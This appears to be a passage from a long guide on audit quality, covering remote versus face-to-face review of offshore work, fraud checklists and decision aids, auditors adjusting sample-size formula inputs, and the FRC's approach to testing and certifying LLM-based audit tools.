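Many firms also appoint people to connect the two teams. In Britain, the FRC suggests a network of "champions" to help onshore teams use the centres well, and Aschauer and Quick found that audit teams often hire someone permanently for such a role. But *Managing the offshoring of audit work* (Canning, O'Dwyer and Boomsma, 2022) found that, in a Big Four setting, these go-betweens struggled to coordinate work across the many boundaries between the teams. Building the role into the firm's structure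 could even widen the divide, perhaps because everyone else stops talking to each other directly once there is an official contact. A go-between should probably arrange conversations between the preparer and the reviewer rather than relay messages. Regular visits and secondments, which the FRC also suggests, would help with this too.

### What happens when the review is remote

In a face-to-face review, the preparer has to explain the work in person. A remote reviewer can read the file alone and send written comments. *Electronic versus face-to-face review* (Brazel, Agoglia and Hatfield, 2004) tested whether the format preparers expect affects their work. One group expected a face-to-face review, a second expected an electronic review and a control group expected none.

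The face-to-face group made better judgments, felt more accountable and relied less on the prior year's workpapers, but was less efficient. The electronic group generally did not differ from the people who expected no review. The study may have missed a modest benefit from electronic review, but the result suggests that firms should not count on preparers being more careful because they expect written comments.

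Reviewers might be able to compensate by being stricter with files they review remotely. Agoglia, Hatfield and Brazel (2009) tested this in *The Effects of Audit Review Format on Review Team Judgments* by having each reviewer judge a file that another participant had prepared under one of the two formats. Preparers who expected an electronic review generally produced weaker documentation, and their reviewers often made worse judgments as a result.

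The researchers traced this to what they called a documentation quality assessment gap, the difference between how good the documentation was and how good the reviewer thought it was. Weak documentation does little harm if the reviewer recognises it as weak and goes back to the evidence, but it does harm if the reviewer gives eight out of ten to a file that deserves five. In a 2007 version of the study, the researchers concluded that electronic reviewers were unable to recognise and compensate for the weaker files. The published version describes only a greater burden on these reviewers. The explanation is also less certain than the main result, because the researchers controlled the review format but only measured the gap.

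Part of the difficulty may come from working on a screen. In *The effect of electronic audit environments on performance*, Bible, Graham and Rosman (2005) gave workpapers with seeded errors to 48 auditors from a Big Four firm, who had six and a half years' experience on average. Those who worked electronically found fewer of the errors than those who worked on paper. Auditors have since had two decades to get used to electronic files, so the size of that effect is probably out of date. *Successful audit workpaper review strategies in electronic environments*, a 2007 follow-up, is more useful now. Rosman, Biggs and colleagues recorded what some of the participants said as they worked. The successful ones spent less effort moving around the file and more on working out how its contents fitted together.

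Distance can also reduce bias in the search for evidence. Preparers often know what their reviewer wants to hear and may look for evidence that supports it. In *The Effect of Review Mode and Reviewer Preference on Auditors' Performance* (Duh, Lin and Liao, 2016), 78 auditors assessed a client's explanation for a change in its accounts receivable, the money its customers owe. Some had a supervisor who tended to trust clients, and others had a skeptical one. When they expected a face-to-face review, those with the skeptical supervisor searched for more evidence against the explanation, and less in favour of it, than those with the trusting one. The difference was smaller under e-mail review. But the auditors' final judgments moved towards the supervisor's view just as much in both formats.

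A sensible compromise is to use a live video review for the difficult parts of a file and written comments for the rest. None of these experiments tested video, but it restores what seemed to matter most in the 2004 study, having to explain the work to someone. The preparer has to know about the review in advance, because the benefit in that study came from how people worked while they expected the conversation. The reviewer should also not say what answer they expect until they have seen the evidence.

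Reviewers already make a similar trade-off when left to themselves. *How Do Audit Workpaper Reviewers Cope with the Conflicting Pressures* (Agoglia, Brazel and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which, according to Duh and colleagues' summary, reviewers considered face-to-face review more effective and electronic review more convenient. Workload pushed them towards electronic review when the risk of misstatement was low, but not when it was high. This works only if reviewers have judged the risk correctly, and they may not be able to choose face-to-face review when the centre is in another country.

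Firms often add more reviewers instead. At some centres that Aschauer and Quick heard about, a group leader checks the work, then the head of the centre, then the onshore team and finally the engagement partner. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If they use the same checklist, they may catch little more than 60%. Bamber and Ramsay's study of specialised reviews, which the Journal of Accountancy summarised, found that having each layer check something different did not improve efficiency. They recommended that seniors and managers both do all-encompassing reviews. It is probably better for the second reviewer to form a view from the evidence before reading the first reviewer's comments.

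### A revenue test that comes back looking complete

The centre returns the lift company's revenue test with all 50 rows filled in. Every contract agrees to the ledger, and every difference has a document reference. A supervisor at the centre has signed the workpaper, and the conclusion is "no exceptions".

Nine of the contracts are for $1,200 a year and run from January to December, which is the company's financial year. The ledger shows $1,200 of revenue for each, but each customer paid only $900. The preparer traced the missing $300 to credit notes that the company issued the following January, and ticked the rows.

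The $300 could be a discount on next year's contract that customers deducted early, in which case this year's revenue is right. But $300 is exactly three months' fees. If the company promised those months free when it signed the contracts, it earned only $900 from each of these customers and overstated its revenue by $2,700 in the sample. Projected to all 1,000 contracts, the overstatement is $2,700 ÷ (50/1,000) = $54,000, which is above the $50,000 limit, but the workpaper lists an error of zero.

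Whether the reviewer finds this depends on which steps the review includes:

| Review step | What the reviewer learns |
|---|---|
| Check that all 50 rows are complete and agree to the ledger | Nothing is missing |
| Check that the conclusion follows from the ticks | It does |
| Redo five random rows using the same instruction | There is a 65% chance of picking an affected contract, but the difference will again agree to a credit note |
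| Read down the column of differences | Nine customers each paid exactly $300 too little |
| Open the contract and credit note for one of the nine | The contract has no free period, but the credit note mentions a salesperson's promise |
| Ask the preparer how they cleared the differences | The instruction asked for a document and not a reason |
| Search all credit notes issued after the year end | Other contracts outside the sample have the same problem |

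The first two steps are easy to do from a distance, and a tidy file will pass both. Redoing some of the work can only catch departures from the instruction, and here the preparer did exactly what the team asked. Reading the differences together takes perhaps a minute and reveals the pattern. The reviewer then has to return to the contracts to find out what the pattern means.

The team should also ask some of the customers what they agreed to, because a salesperson who made an unauthorised promise may not admit it. If the customers confirm the free months, the team needs to correct the instruction and check any other tests that used it. Sending the workpaper back with a note to "explain differences" risks getting nine neat explanations of the same kind.

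### Giving feedback and recording who did what

Reviewers may put less effort into feedback when the preparer is far away. NC State's *Senior Staff Give More Constructive Feedback* (2024) describes an experiment in which Andiola, Brazel and two colleagues gave 136 audit seniors a workpaper containing four errors. They told some seniors that the preparer worked in the same office and others that the preparer worked in an office abroad. They also varied whether the preparer was likely to work on the same audit again.

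In this experiment, the seniors explained errors and coached more when the preparer was local. Expecting to work with the preparer again made a bigger difference, and it helped whether the preparer was local or foreign. Without that expectation, some seniors fixed mistakes without telling the preparer. The foreign preparer worked at an ordinary office of the firm rather than an offshore centre, but the result suggests that reviewers may coach less under ticketing systems, where they may never work with the same person twice.

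Reviewers who coached better also found more of the errors, possibly because explaining a mistake requires a proper understanding of the test. The workpaper in the 2018 version of the study looked carefully prepared and already reported a $194,318 misstatement, but the preparer had swapped the details of two invoices, recorded an expense covering two periods in only one, and left out a payment large enough to require testing. One comment that scored badly for coaching just told the preparer to check documents more carefully and redo the work, while one that scored well asked when particular goods had arrived and where else the company might have recorded the cost.

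Coaching may not have caused the improvement in error detection, though. The researchers did not assign seniors to coach well or badly, and conscientious seniors are probably better at both coaching and finding errors. Coaching also made reviews longer. But a reviewer who has to write down why each correction matters will at least look at the evidence again, so coaching seems worth the time on any test that the centre will repeat.

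The FRC suggests two-way feedback, which would let a preparer point out that an instruction was unclear. It also wants the British firm to have a say in how centres appraise, pay and promote their staff, and to reward skepticism there. This could matter more than the comments on any one file, because a preparer whose manager counts completed tickets has a good reason to clear a $300 difference without investigating it.

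Silent corrections also make the firm's records misleading. If reviewers quietly fix eight of a centre's 20 errors, the firm records only 12, and partners may send the centre harder work because it looks more accurate than it is. Members of onshore teams told Aschauer and Quick that they already found it difficult to trace the causes of a centre's errors, because they could not see how it had done the work. The file should therefore name the preparer and each reviewer, and keep the instruction, the questions and the answers. It should also list every error, including those the reviewer corrected, and record whether the preparer's work or the instruction caused it. In the lift company's case, retraining the preparer would help very little if the next person received the same instruction.

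## Choosing the form of a checklist or scoring tool

The lift company's revenue test went wrong because of its instruction. A checklist or scoring tool is an instruction that a firm reuses on hundreds of audits, so one gap can cause the same miss many times. Its form matters as well as its contents. In experiments, some forms made auditors better at recognising fraud risk, others made them worse, and auditors could manipulate one widely used kind of tool to get the answer they wanted.

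### How the main forms work

A checklist directs the user's attention. A fraud checklist might remind the lift company's auditor to find out whether sales staff earn bonuses for new contracts and whether revenue jumped in the last month of the year. The auditor still has to decide what the answers mean together.

A formula does the adding up. In a logit model, a common statistical formula for estimating probabilities, each warning sign adds a fixed weight to a score z, which the model converts into a probability of fraud:

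p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the score starts at −3, bonuses add 1.5 and a late jump in revenue adds 1. The lift company then scores −0.5, which gives a probability of 38%, compared with 5% for a company with neither sign. A statistician would estimate the weights from past cases, and the model would apply them the same way every time. But a rumour about free months adds nothing to the score unless somebody included rumours in the model.

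In many tools, the auditor judges each factor and a formula combines the judgments. Farewell (2001), in *Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors*, cites two earlier studies that showed the benefit of dividing the work this way.

An expert system is software that questions the user and applies rules drawn from specialists. Its questions can depend on earlier answers, so an auditor who reports bonuses might next have to say who approves unusual contract terms. Hayes (2006) writes in *An Examination of the Factors That Influence an Auditor's Decision* that expert systems are meant to make up for what the user lacks, such as experience, while simple aids such as checklists mainly structure the task.

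A standard audit programme prescribes procedures, such as comparing 50 contracts with the ledger. It largely determines how the team responds to a risk, while the other forms help the auditor judge the risk.

### Experiments on fraud aids

Fraud is an obvious use for an aid because most auditors rarely see it. Loebbecke and colleagues surveyed audit partners in 1989 and concluded, in Hayes's summary, that fraud is too uncommon for auditors to learn much about it from experience.

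In the same year, Pincus gave some auditors a red-flag questionnaire, which lists circumstances that suggest fraud, and had others work without it. Hayes reports that those with the questionnaire gathered information more completely and uniformly.

Auditors also have to interpret the warning signs they gather. In a 1997 experiment by Zimbelman, also summarised by Hayes, auditors who had to assess fraud risk separately from other risks spent longer reading the warning signs. This did not help them tell the honest client from the fraudulent one, and they budgeted extra hours for both.

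*Reliance on Decision Aids* (Eining, Jones and Loebbecke, 1997) compared auditors who used a checklist, a logit model or an expert system with auditors who had no aid. The auditors assessed cases with different levels of fraud risk and chose what to do about them. Those with the expert system distinguished best between the levels. Those with the logit model did better than both the checklist users and the unaided auditors. The expert system's users also chose more consistent follow-up actions than the logit model's users.

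This suggests that auditors need more help combining warning signs than finding them. It is less clear why the expert system beat the logit model. The logit model only gave a suggested rating, whereas the researchers designed the expert system to involve users more and make them more willing to rely on it. Either the system's questioning of users or their greater reliance on it could explain the result. If it was the reliance, the system would help only as long as its advice was good.

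The results of a later experiment were less favourable to standard tools. In *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, Asare and Wright (2004) gave 69 auditors a real fraud case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist, organised by the categories in the fraud standard of the time, and some had a standard audit programme. The auditors assessed the risk and designed procedures, and the researchers compared these procedures with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

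Auditors with the checklist rated the fraud risk lower than those without it. Auditors with the standard programme designed less effective procedures and were no more willing to consult fraud specialists.

Because the case was a real fraud, a lower risk rating was less accurate. But a checklist that lowers every rating would also reduce false alarms at honest companies, and an experiment with a single fraudulent client cannot measure that benefit. The harm from the standard programme is harder to discount, because weak procedures can miss a fraud even when the auditor suspects one.

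A list of warning signs can make a fraud look less likely, possibly because even a fraudulent company shows only some of the signs, and an auditor who has just answered "no" 30 times may feel reassured. People also tend to give telling evidence less weight when it comes mixed with irrelevant facts. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood found in an experiment with senior auditors that those who had a list of fraud factors lowered their assessments more in response to irrelevant facts than those without one. A logit model avoids this problem because an irrelevant fact adds zero to the score.

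Asare and Wright also found that auditors who rated the risk higher did not plan better procedures, although they were more eager to consult a specialist. A tool that improves the rating may therefore achieve little unless the rating leads to action. A firm could require teams to call a fraud specialist when the score is above a certain level, which would make it harder for a busy team to note a high risk and carry on as before.

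### Working backward to a sample size

Audit firms also use formulas to decide how many items to test. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US professional body, publishes one for auditors who choose sample sizes by judgment rather than full statistical methods:

sample size = (book value ÷ tolerable misstatement) × assurance factor

The assurance factor comes from a table with two scales. The auditor chooses words from one scale to describe the risk of misstatement before the audit's own tests, and from the other to describe how much the team is relying on other procedures to find the same errors.

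Farewell reprints the case that researchers used in three experiments on this formula. The client makes parts for small appliances. It has total assets of $50,783,000 and holds $3,758,000 of repair supplies, made up of about 6,000 different items. An AICPA worksheet gives the tolerable misstatement:

- Materiality for the whole audit = $178,000 + 0.00312 × ($50,783,000 − $30,000,000) = $242,843
- Tolerable misstatement = ⅔ × $242,843 = $161,895
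- Book value ÷ tolerable misstatement = $3,758,000 ÷ $161,895 = 23.2

Multiplying 23.2 by each assurance factor in the 1999 table, and rounding up, gives these sample sizes:

| Risk of misstatement | No reliance on other procedures | Little | Moderate | Substantial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 70 | 63 | 54 | 47 |
| Slightly below maximum | 63 | 56 | 47 | 38 |
| Moderate | 54 | 49 | 38 | 28 |
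| Low | 47 | 38 | 28 | 24 |

Suppose an auditor chooses "moderate" on both scales and gets a sample size of 38. Many of the supplies are at remote sites and slow to inspect, and the auditor had expected to test about 28. Changing the reliance on other procedures from "moderate" to "substantial" produces exactly 28. An auditor who makes this change is working backward, adjusting the inputs until the tool gives the answer they already had in mind. The workpaper will show a correct calculation, and a reviewer who repeats it will get the same number.

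The change matters because the smaller sample is more likely to miss an error. If the supplies were overstated by exactly the tolerable amount, one dollar in every 23.2 would be wrong. A random sample of n dollars would miss every wrong one with probability (1 − 1/23.2)ⁿ, which is about 19% for 38 items and 29% for 28. The formula allows this higher risk on the assumption that the other procedures will catch more errors, so if those procedures are actually only moderately good, nothing offsets it.

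Kachelmeier and Messier first found signs of this behaviour in 1990. As Farewell describes the experiment, one group of auditors used an earlier version of the formula and saw the resulting sample size. Another group supplied the inputs without knowing how they would be combined, and the researchers did the calculation. The second group's inputs produced significantly larger samples. Both groups had judged the same client, so the most likely explanation is that auditors who could see the sample size adjusted their inputs to reduce it.

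The AICPA later revised the formula, and Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen (2001), in *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance*, repeated the test with 149 experienced auditors. The new version gave significantly smaller samples, which no longer exceeded the ones auditors chose by intuition. Auditors still worked backward. Adding an optional worksheet for tolerable misstatement did not stop this, but it made sample sizes vary less from one auditor to the next.

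Both experiments inferred from differences between groups that participants were working backward. Farewell observed it directly, using software that recorded every input by audit seniors and managers at Grant Thornton. Of the 70 auditors in her main comparison, 21 went back and changed their inputs after seeing the result. The 21 included 15 of the 46 who used their own firm's formula and six of the 24 who used the AICPA's, a difference that chance could easily explain. Experience with a tool therefore seems unlikely to stop auditors from working backward, although some of the 46 had used their firm's version only once or twice.

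The average effect was small. Across everyone who used the firm's formula, the mean sample fell from about 21 items to 20, and with the AICPA's it fell from about 38 to 37. Some auditors worked backward to get a larger sample, and some ended up with the sample size they had started with. The choice of formula made a much bigger difference, about 17 items for the same client. A firm should therefore worry first about whether its formula is right, and then about individual audits in which someone has understated the risk.

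Farewell also looked at whether the sample sizes still made sense, since auditors who assumed that the team had tested more of the company's controls should have chosen smaller samples. The correlation between assumed control testing and sample size was −0.25 before auditors changed their inputs and −0.18 afterwards. She describes working backward as reducing or eliminating the relationship, but these figures support only a reduction.

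### Making inputs harder to steer

The firm's own rules may create some of the pressure to work backward. At the time of Farewell's study, Grant Thornton required a written justification from any auditor who departed from the formula's sample size by ten or more. Changing a description from "moderate" to "substantial" is much easier than writing that justification.

Auditors who disagree with a tool may also have a legal reason to prefer a file that appears to follow it. In an experiment reported in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures* (1995), jurists considered auditors more liable when they had an aid and did not fully use it than when they had none. Following the aid exactly did not reduce liability when the aid failed to find the error. The experiment did not test whether auditors prefer such files.

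Working backward can also be a legitimate way to correct an error. An auditor who sees a strange answer and finds a typing mistake should fix it. Farewell had to drop 24 of her 134 participants because they had entered the wrong figure for total assets, revenue or the account balance.

The wording of the scales also causes problems. Research that Farewell reviews found that people attach very different probabilities to phrases of this kind, and that the probabilities vary more between people than they do for the same person on different occasions. An auditor who moves from "moderate" to "substantial" may sincerely believe that the second word fits better.

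Locking the inputs would stop auditors from steering the tool's answer, but it would also stop them from correcting typing mistakes. It seems better for the tool to save the first set of inputs and the first answer, and to require a reason for every later change. The reviewer could then see that the sample size was changed from 38 to 28. A firm should also ask for the same justification whether an auditor changes an input or overrides the answer, so that neither is easier than the other.

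Better definitions would also help. For example, the form could reserve "substantial" for cases where the auditor can name the other procedure and explain how it would reveal an error of the tolerable size. This takes more work than picking a word, but it gives the reviewer something to check.

### The case for standardising

Standard tools can lower fraud ratings and weaken procedures, but they can also make work more consistent across a firm and easier to hand to staff elsewhere. Two teams with similar clients should do similar amounts of work, and the drop in variation with the AICPA's worksheet suggests that a common tool helps. One audit leader told the PCAOB that two rival firms had an advantage during the pandemic because their more standardised processes let them bring in staff from any location. An offshore centre presumably benefits in the same way, since its staff do not have to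 learn each team's habits.

In inspections and interviews at six large US firms, the PCAOB's staff observed that firms with more centralised structures and more standardised processes, tools and templates appeared to have fewer Part I.A deficiencies. Two of the six had made these changes several years earlier, and the other four were still at various stages of making them. The staff wrote only that standardisation "may be correlated with audit quality".

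That caution is right, because six firms is a very small sample. Even if the two early standardisers had the two lowest deficiency rates, chance alone would produce that match about 7% of the time, since there are 15 ways to pick two firms out of six.

The same staff also found that deficiency rates over three years were lowest at the firms where the most interviewed partners had started their careers, and highest at the firms where the fewest had. Partners who started at a firm may know its methods better, or a well-run firm may find it easier both to keep its people and to agree on templates. Because partners' backgrounds and agreement on templates follow the same ranking of only six firms, it is almost impossible to tell which explains the deficiency rates.

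The interviews are not independent evidence of cause either. People at one firm suggested that too little standardisation might explain its rising deficiencies, because teams had been largely free to choose how to document their work. They may well be right, but they knew that their firm had poor results and had begun a reorganisation in 2023 to fix them, which gave them a ready-made explanation. About 65% of those interviewed there listed centralisation and standard templates among the firm's important investments. Some also complained of fatigue from the many changes, and the head of the audit practice thought quality might suffer before it improved.

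A firm that is still introducing its templates could get much better evidence by starting in randomly chosen offices and comparing their error rates with those of the other offices. It should also make clear whether the templates are compulsory. The PCAOB found that some firms had left this vague and that their teams used the tools inconsistently. Inconsistent use would make any comparison hard to interpret.

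Standardising also spreads any flaws in the tool. The AICPA's revised formula replaced assurance factors of 1.5 to 6 with factors of 1 to 3. The change may have been reasonable, since auditors were relying more on other kinds of evidence. But if it had been a mistake, every auditor who followed the formula would have tested too little, and comparing teams' work would not have revealed the problem.

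### Leaving room for risks that are not on the list

Lists of warning signs usually come from known frauds. In *Auditor Involvement in the Detection of Fraud*, Albrecht, Cherrington and colleagues (1980) reviewed the literature to develop a red-flag checklist. Relying on known frauds helps keep out signs that merely sound suspicious, but it leaves out methods of fraud that nobody has detected yet.

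Copying what other auditors look at is not a safe way to choose checklist items. North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the benchmarks auditors most often use to judge fraud risk are less effective than some they use less often. A firm that builds its checklist by surveying its partners could easily end up with the popular benchmarks.

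Prompting auditors to think about management's goals seems to widen their search. In an experiment described in the dissertation *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors who had to link a client's warning signs and unusual figures explicitly to those goals identified more of the relevant fraud risks. For the lift company, the auditor might start from management's need to show growth to renew a bank loan, and then work out how it could fake that growth. This could lead the auditor to think of free months hidden in side agreements or backdated contracts, even if neither is on a checklist.

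This prompt gave auditors a line of reasoning but left them to identify the risks. In Asare and Wright's experiment, the checklist listed categories of risk and the standard programme listed procedures. Each may have made it easier for auditors to stop once they had completed it. An expert system could prompt reasoning or make it easier to stop, depending on whether it asks open questions or only asks the user to confirm items that its designers had in mind.

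A firm could combine the forms. Auditors would first write down how this particular management might misstate these accounts. They would then use the checklist to catch what they had missed, and a formula to combine the factors that have known weights. The order probably matters, because reading 40 listed risks first would make it harder to think of others. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, so a firm should try it on a few audits first.

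Teams should get the standard programme last, after they have written down the risks, and it should serve as a minimum. Some procedures belong in every revenue test, and having each team reinvent them would be wasteful. But the programme should also require the team to match each risk with a procedure that would detect it, and to add one where the standard list has none. The firm can check whether teams are doing this by counting the additions. If 100 teams with very different clients all return the programme unchanged, they are probably treating it as the whole job.

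## Testing a tool before use and monitoring it afterwards

A firm can give a new preparer at an offshore centre a few tasks at first and stop if reviewers find mistakes. But a new tool may reach hundreds of audits in the same month, so large firms certify most tools centrally before audit teams may use them.

The most detailed public account of how audit firms test and monitor their tools is the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025), which covers the six largest firms in Britain. The regulator's staff read the firms' policies and templates, met each firm and looked at a small sample of tools. Most firms had well-established processes, but some processes were less mature and had no written policy. The review does not measure how many errors the tools catch. The firms supplied their answers in 2024, so some have probably changed their practice since.

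The FRC followed with advice on newer technology in March 2026, in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). This is the first such guidance from any audit regulator and is not a response to known failures, according to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* states that eight audit firms have representatives on the working group that developed the guidance. Their involvement probably made the guidance more practical, but it may also help explain why nearly every threshold is left to the firms' judgment.

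### How an AI tool can harm an audit

Suppose the lift company's auditor has a tool that reads all 1,000 service contracts and picks out those most likely to cause revenue errors. The FRC describes a hypothetical tool of this kind. Software splits each contract into numbered passages, and a large language model (LLM), the kind of generative AI that works with text, extracts terms that may signal risk. Some terms, such as a refund clause, count as warning signs whenever they appear. The model evaluates others in a separate step, for example to determine whether the customer receives the service over time. A calculator then adds up the weighted signs to give each contract a score, and the auditor tests every contract above a threshold.

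One risk is deficient output. The model might overlook a cancellation clause, invent one, distort its meaning, reason badly about it or treat two identical clauses differently. The tool can also fail even when every part works as designed, because information may change between steps. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool rates a company's controls one at a time and adds up the results. It has no instruction to check for weaknesses that the controls share, so its overall rating is too favourable.

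Agentic tools add another source of error because an LLM may also plan the work. In a long task, the system may repeatedly compress its original instructions to save space, until its goal has changed slightly. A tool instructed to find revenue recorded too early could end up only checking that each contract has a start date.

Misuse is a separate risk, since an auditor can draw the wrong conclusion from correct output. For example, a tool might search a contract for leases and summarise what it finds. An auditor who mistakes this for a summary of the whole contract may not look for other obligations that belong in the accounts.

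The remaining risk is a non-compliant methodology, in which the firm's rules allow an approach that falls short of auditing standards. The lift company's tool covers every contract, but it gives weaker evidence about each one than an auditor would get by reading it and checking the payments. If the firm let teams treat every low-scoring contract as fully tested, the teams could follow the rules and still lack enough evidence.

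The FRC groups ways to reduce deficient output into system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight. Design includes splitting a large task into smaller ones, using a calculator for arithmetic and having a second model check the first one's output. To reduce misuse, it recommends training, review by other team members and explainable output. For methodology, it suggests that the people who write the firm's audit rules work with the tool's developers throughout.

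Requiring the tool to cite the passage behind each finding is particularly useful because a reviewer can check the finding against the passage. But citations mainly help reviewers catch false findings. If the tool overlooks a free period, there is no citation to check, so the firm has to measure omissions another way.

### Defining the use and examining the tool

Certification starts with defining what the tool is for. The FRC certifies a tool for a particular use, because the same model may read short lift contracts well and long construction contracts badly. A broad definition means fewer certifications, but each needs more testing. The definition should also cover how teams will rely on the output, because a tool used to decide which contracts go unread needs to be more accurate than one used to suggest which to read first.

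Most of the six firms recorded this kind of information in 2024, including whether a tool was for assessing risk or gathering evidence. But most put all centrally certified tools through the same process, whatever their risk. That seems a poor use of effort, since a mistake in a revenue tool can do much more damage than one in a tool that formats schedules.

Some tools did not go through the central process. The FRC found that some firms exempted tools used by only a "small number" of teams, leaving those teams to assess the tools themselves. Some of the assessment forms did not make clear whether teams had to complete them. Some older tools had also never been formally certified, although the firms said they had tested these tools when they introduced them.

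The next step is to examine the tool's inputs and logic. A firm can read the code of a traditional tool, but it usually cannot see an LLM's training data or internal workings because another company built the model. The FRC says this may affect how much testing the firm needs, but does not treat it as a reason to reject a model. In separate guidance on documentation, the FRC notes that a clear record of a tool's development and governance is more important because many models are a "black box".

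The firm can still examine the instructions its staff wrote for the model and the documents the model will use, but not the prompts that audit teams will write themselves, because those don't exist yet. A central test therefore provides more confidence when teams have to use prewritten prompts.

Auditors need to check the client's inputs on each audit. All six firms made audit teams responsible for ensuring that the data they entered was complete and accurate, though some certification templates did not mention this. If the lift company uploads 960 of its 1,000 contracts and leaves out the 40 with side agreements, even a perfect reading tool will not find those agreements.

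### Choosing the test cases

All six firms tested whether their tools worked as intended, for instance by comparing a tool's output with the answer they expected. For generative AI, the FRC suggests several kinds of case, which might look like this for the lift company's tool:

| Kind of case | Contracts to include |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard annual contracts, some with a free period or a right to cancel |
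| Edge | A cancellation right that applies only if a lift fails twice in a month |
| Diverse | Scanned, handwritten and very long contracts from different kinds of customer |
| Known problem | Ambiguous terms that the tool should refer to a person, to test for overconfidence |

The firm should test the individual steps as well as the whole tool. If the model extracts 95% of the important clauses and then correctly evaluates 95% of those, it handles only about 90% correctly overall. Testing each step shows which one to fix. The firm should also run the tool on the same contract several times, because LLM output can vary.

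The people who write the prompts should not see the final test cases. In another of the FRC's examples, a firm improves its prompts after finding deficiencies in early tests. This is sensible, but the improved prompts may work better on those documents than on others. The firm needs to test the tool on new documents to find out whether it has improved in general.

The regulator expects many tests of LLM output to be qualitative, and suggests marking the output against structured criteria. But some errors are easy to count. For example, a firm can measure how often the tool overlooks a free period by planting free periods in contracts and counting the misses.

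### What a seeded-error test can establish

Suppose the certification team plants 60 errors in a large set of contracts and the tool catches all of them. Using the same zero-failure formula as for the offshore audits, the highest miss rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the tool misses one of the 60, the upper bound rises to about 7.7%. Either bound would be well below the 12.5% detection risk that the lift company's auditor could accept in the earlier example, if the tool were the only check.

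But the bound applies only to errors like the planted ones. If the 60 consist of 20 free periods, 20 cancellation rights and 20 refund clauses, each kind is tested on only 20 cases, so its upper bound is about 14%. The test provides no bound for kinds of error that nobody planted. Suppose the tool misses 4.9% of errors of the three planted kinds, but misses every error in which one contract changes the terms of another. If errors of that last kind make up a fifth of the real errors, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 4.9% + 20% ≈ 24%, almost twice the acceptable level.

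The 60 errors must also be reasonably independent. Copying one free-period clause into 60 contracts and changing the customer's name is closer to one test than to 60. The set should include plenty of error-free contracts to measure false alarms.

Misstatements from past audits are a good source of seeded errors, especially those that a preparer missed and a reviewer caught. Firms may find some in the record of corrected errors that they should keep for offshore work. These won't include errors that nobody found, so firms should also ask fraud specialists to invent some without seeing the prompts.

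### Stating the limits and releasing the tool

Testing usually reveals something the tool does badly. The FRC found that only two of the six firms explicitly recorded tools' limitations or restrictions on use in their certification templates. The others said they would tell users about limits through training and guidance where relevant.

This does not mean that four firms hid the limits. A user is also more likely to read a short guide than a certification form, but formal training was typically available only for global tools that many audits would use. Putting the limits on the form also makes the person approving the tool decide whether those limits are acceptable. A useful entry would be specific, such as "do not use for handwritten contracts" or "does not compare a contract with later amendments". The tool should show the same warning when an auditor opens it.

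Firms often piloted a tool before full release, sometimes on lower-risk audits of unlisted companies. This limits the damage if the tool fails, but such audits may contain few errors for it to find. A pilot without problems may show that the software runs and that people can use it, but give little evidence of how often it misses errors.

The FRC notes that in a limited release, teams often carry out the usual procedure in full alongside the AI one. This takes more time, but it lets the firm estimate how many real errors the tool misses. Suppose that across the pilot audits, the usual procedure finds 30 errors and the tool finds 40, including 24 of those 30. This suggests that the tool catches about 80% of errors. If the two methods' misses are independent, there were about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 errors in total. Together the methods found 46, so about four went undetected.

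The true number is probably higher, because errors that are hard for a person to notice may also be hard for the tool to detect. The comparison works only if the people doing the usual procedure don't see the tool's results first.

### When testing can replace review

A firm can gain confidence in a tool's output by testing the tool beforehand or by having people check what it produces. The FRC accepts that these can partly substitute for each other. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it properly, less review may be appropriate. Teams should review more if the tool often makes mistakes or if they can use it in unpredictable ways.

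In one of the regulator's two worked examples, a tool summarises a company's board minutes to help the auditor assess risk. The auditor still has to read the minutes, so the firm can certify the tool even though it sometimes leaves things out. The other example is the contract tool described earlier. Nobody reviews each contract's classification. Auditors check only whether the overall result fits what they know about the company, and stay alert for signs of trouble when they test the selected contracts. The firm therefore needs much stronger test results to certify this tool.

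A tool with a fairly high miss rate can still improve an audit. In the earlier example, a random sample of 50 lift contracts had only about a 23% chance of including any of the five with a problem clause. A tool that reads all 1,000 contracts but misses 20% of problem clauses will almost certainly flag at least one of the five if its misses are independent. Even if the five clauses have the same wording, so that the tool catches all of them or none, it has an 80% chance of catching them. The FRC argues more generally that a higher risk of deficient output may be tolerable if audit risk is still lower than with the alternative.

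Replacing review with testing is riskier when the client differs from the test cases. The FRC calls test performance "a good proxy" for the contract tool's performance in real use, but in its example the firm tests a diverse and representative range of contracts and restricts which audits may use the tool. Test performance is a much weaker proxy without those conditions.

A firm also takes a risk if it cuts review on the grounds that the tool refers difficult cases to a person. The model in the example refers a clause when its confidence is low, so an auditor will see the clauses it finds ambiguous but not those it misreads with high confidence. When the firm tests the tool, it should count how many of the errors were in cases the tool referred to a person. If few were, the referrals are a weak safeguard.

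The two safeguards can also undermine each other. The certification team may accept a 20% miss rate because auditors will also read the documents. If the auditors miss 25% of errors and the misses are independent, 5% of errors get past both. But auditors who know that the firm has certified the tool may skim the documents. If they miss 75%, 15% get past both, even though neither group has broken a rule. The certification team should therefore state exactly what review it expects auditors to do, and the firm should check that they do it.

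Reviewing a tool's output is a poor substitute for testing the tool when its errors are rare omissions. Suppose the tool checks 1,000 lift contracts and flags 50, including three of the five bad ones. The other two are among the 950 it did not flag. An auditor who reads 50 of those 950 at random has only about a 10% chance of finding at least one bad contract. If 100 similar audits each did this, the firm could expect to find about ten missed contracts. Reading some unflagged items is therefore worth more to the firm than to any one audit, and the firm should collect the results centrally.

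### Monitoring and recertifying

In 2024 the six firms mainly monitored how many teams used their more popular tools, typically for licensing, and one reported usage against targets. None formally measured how its tools affected audit quality, although the FRC understood that firms were looking to develop ways to do so.

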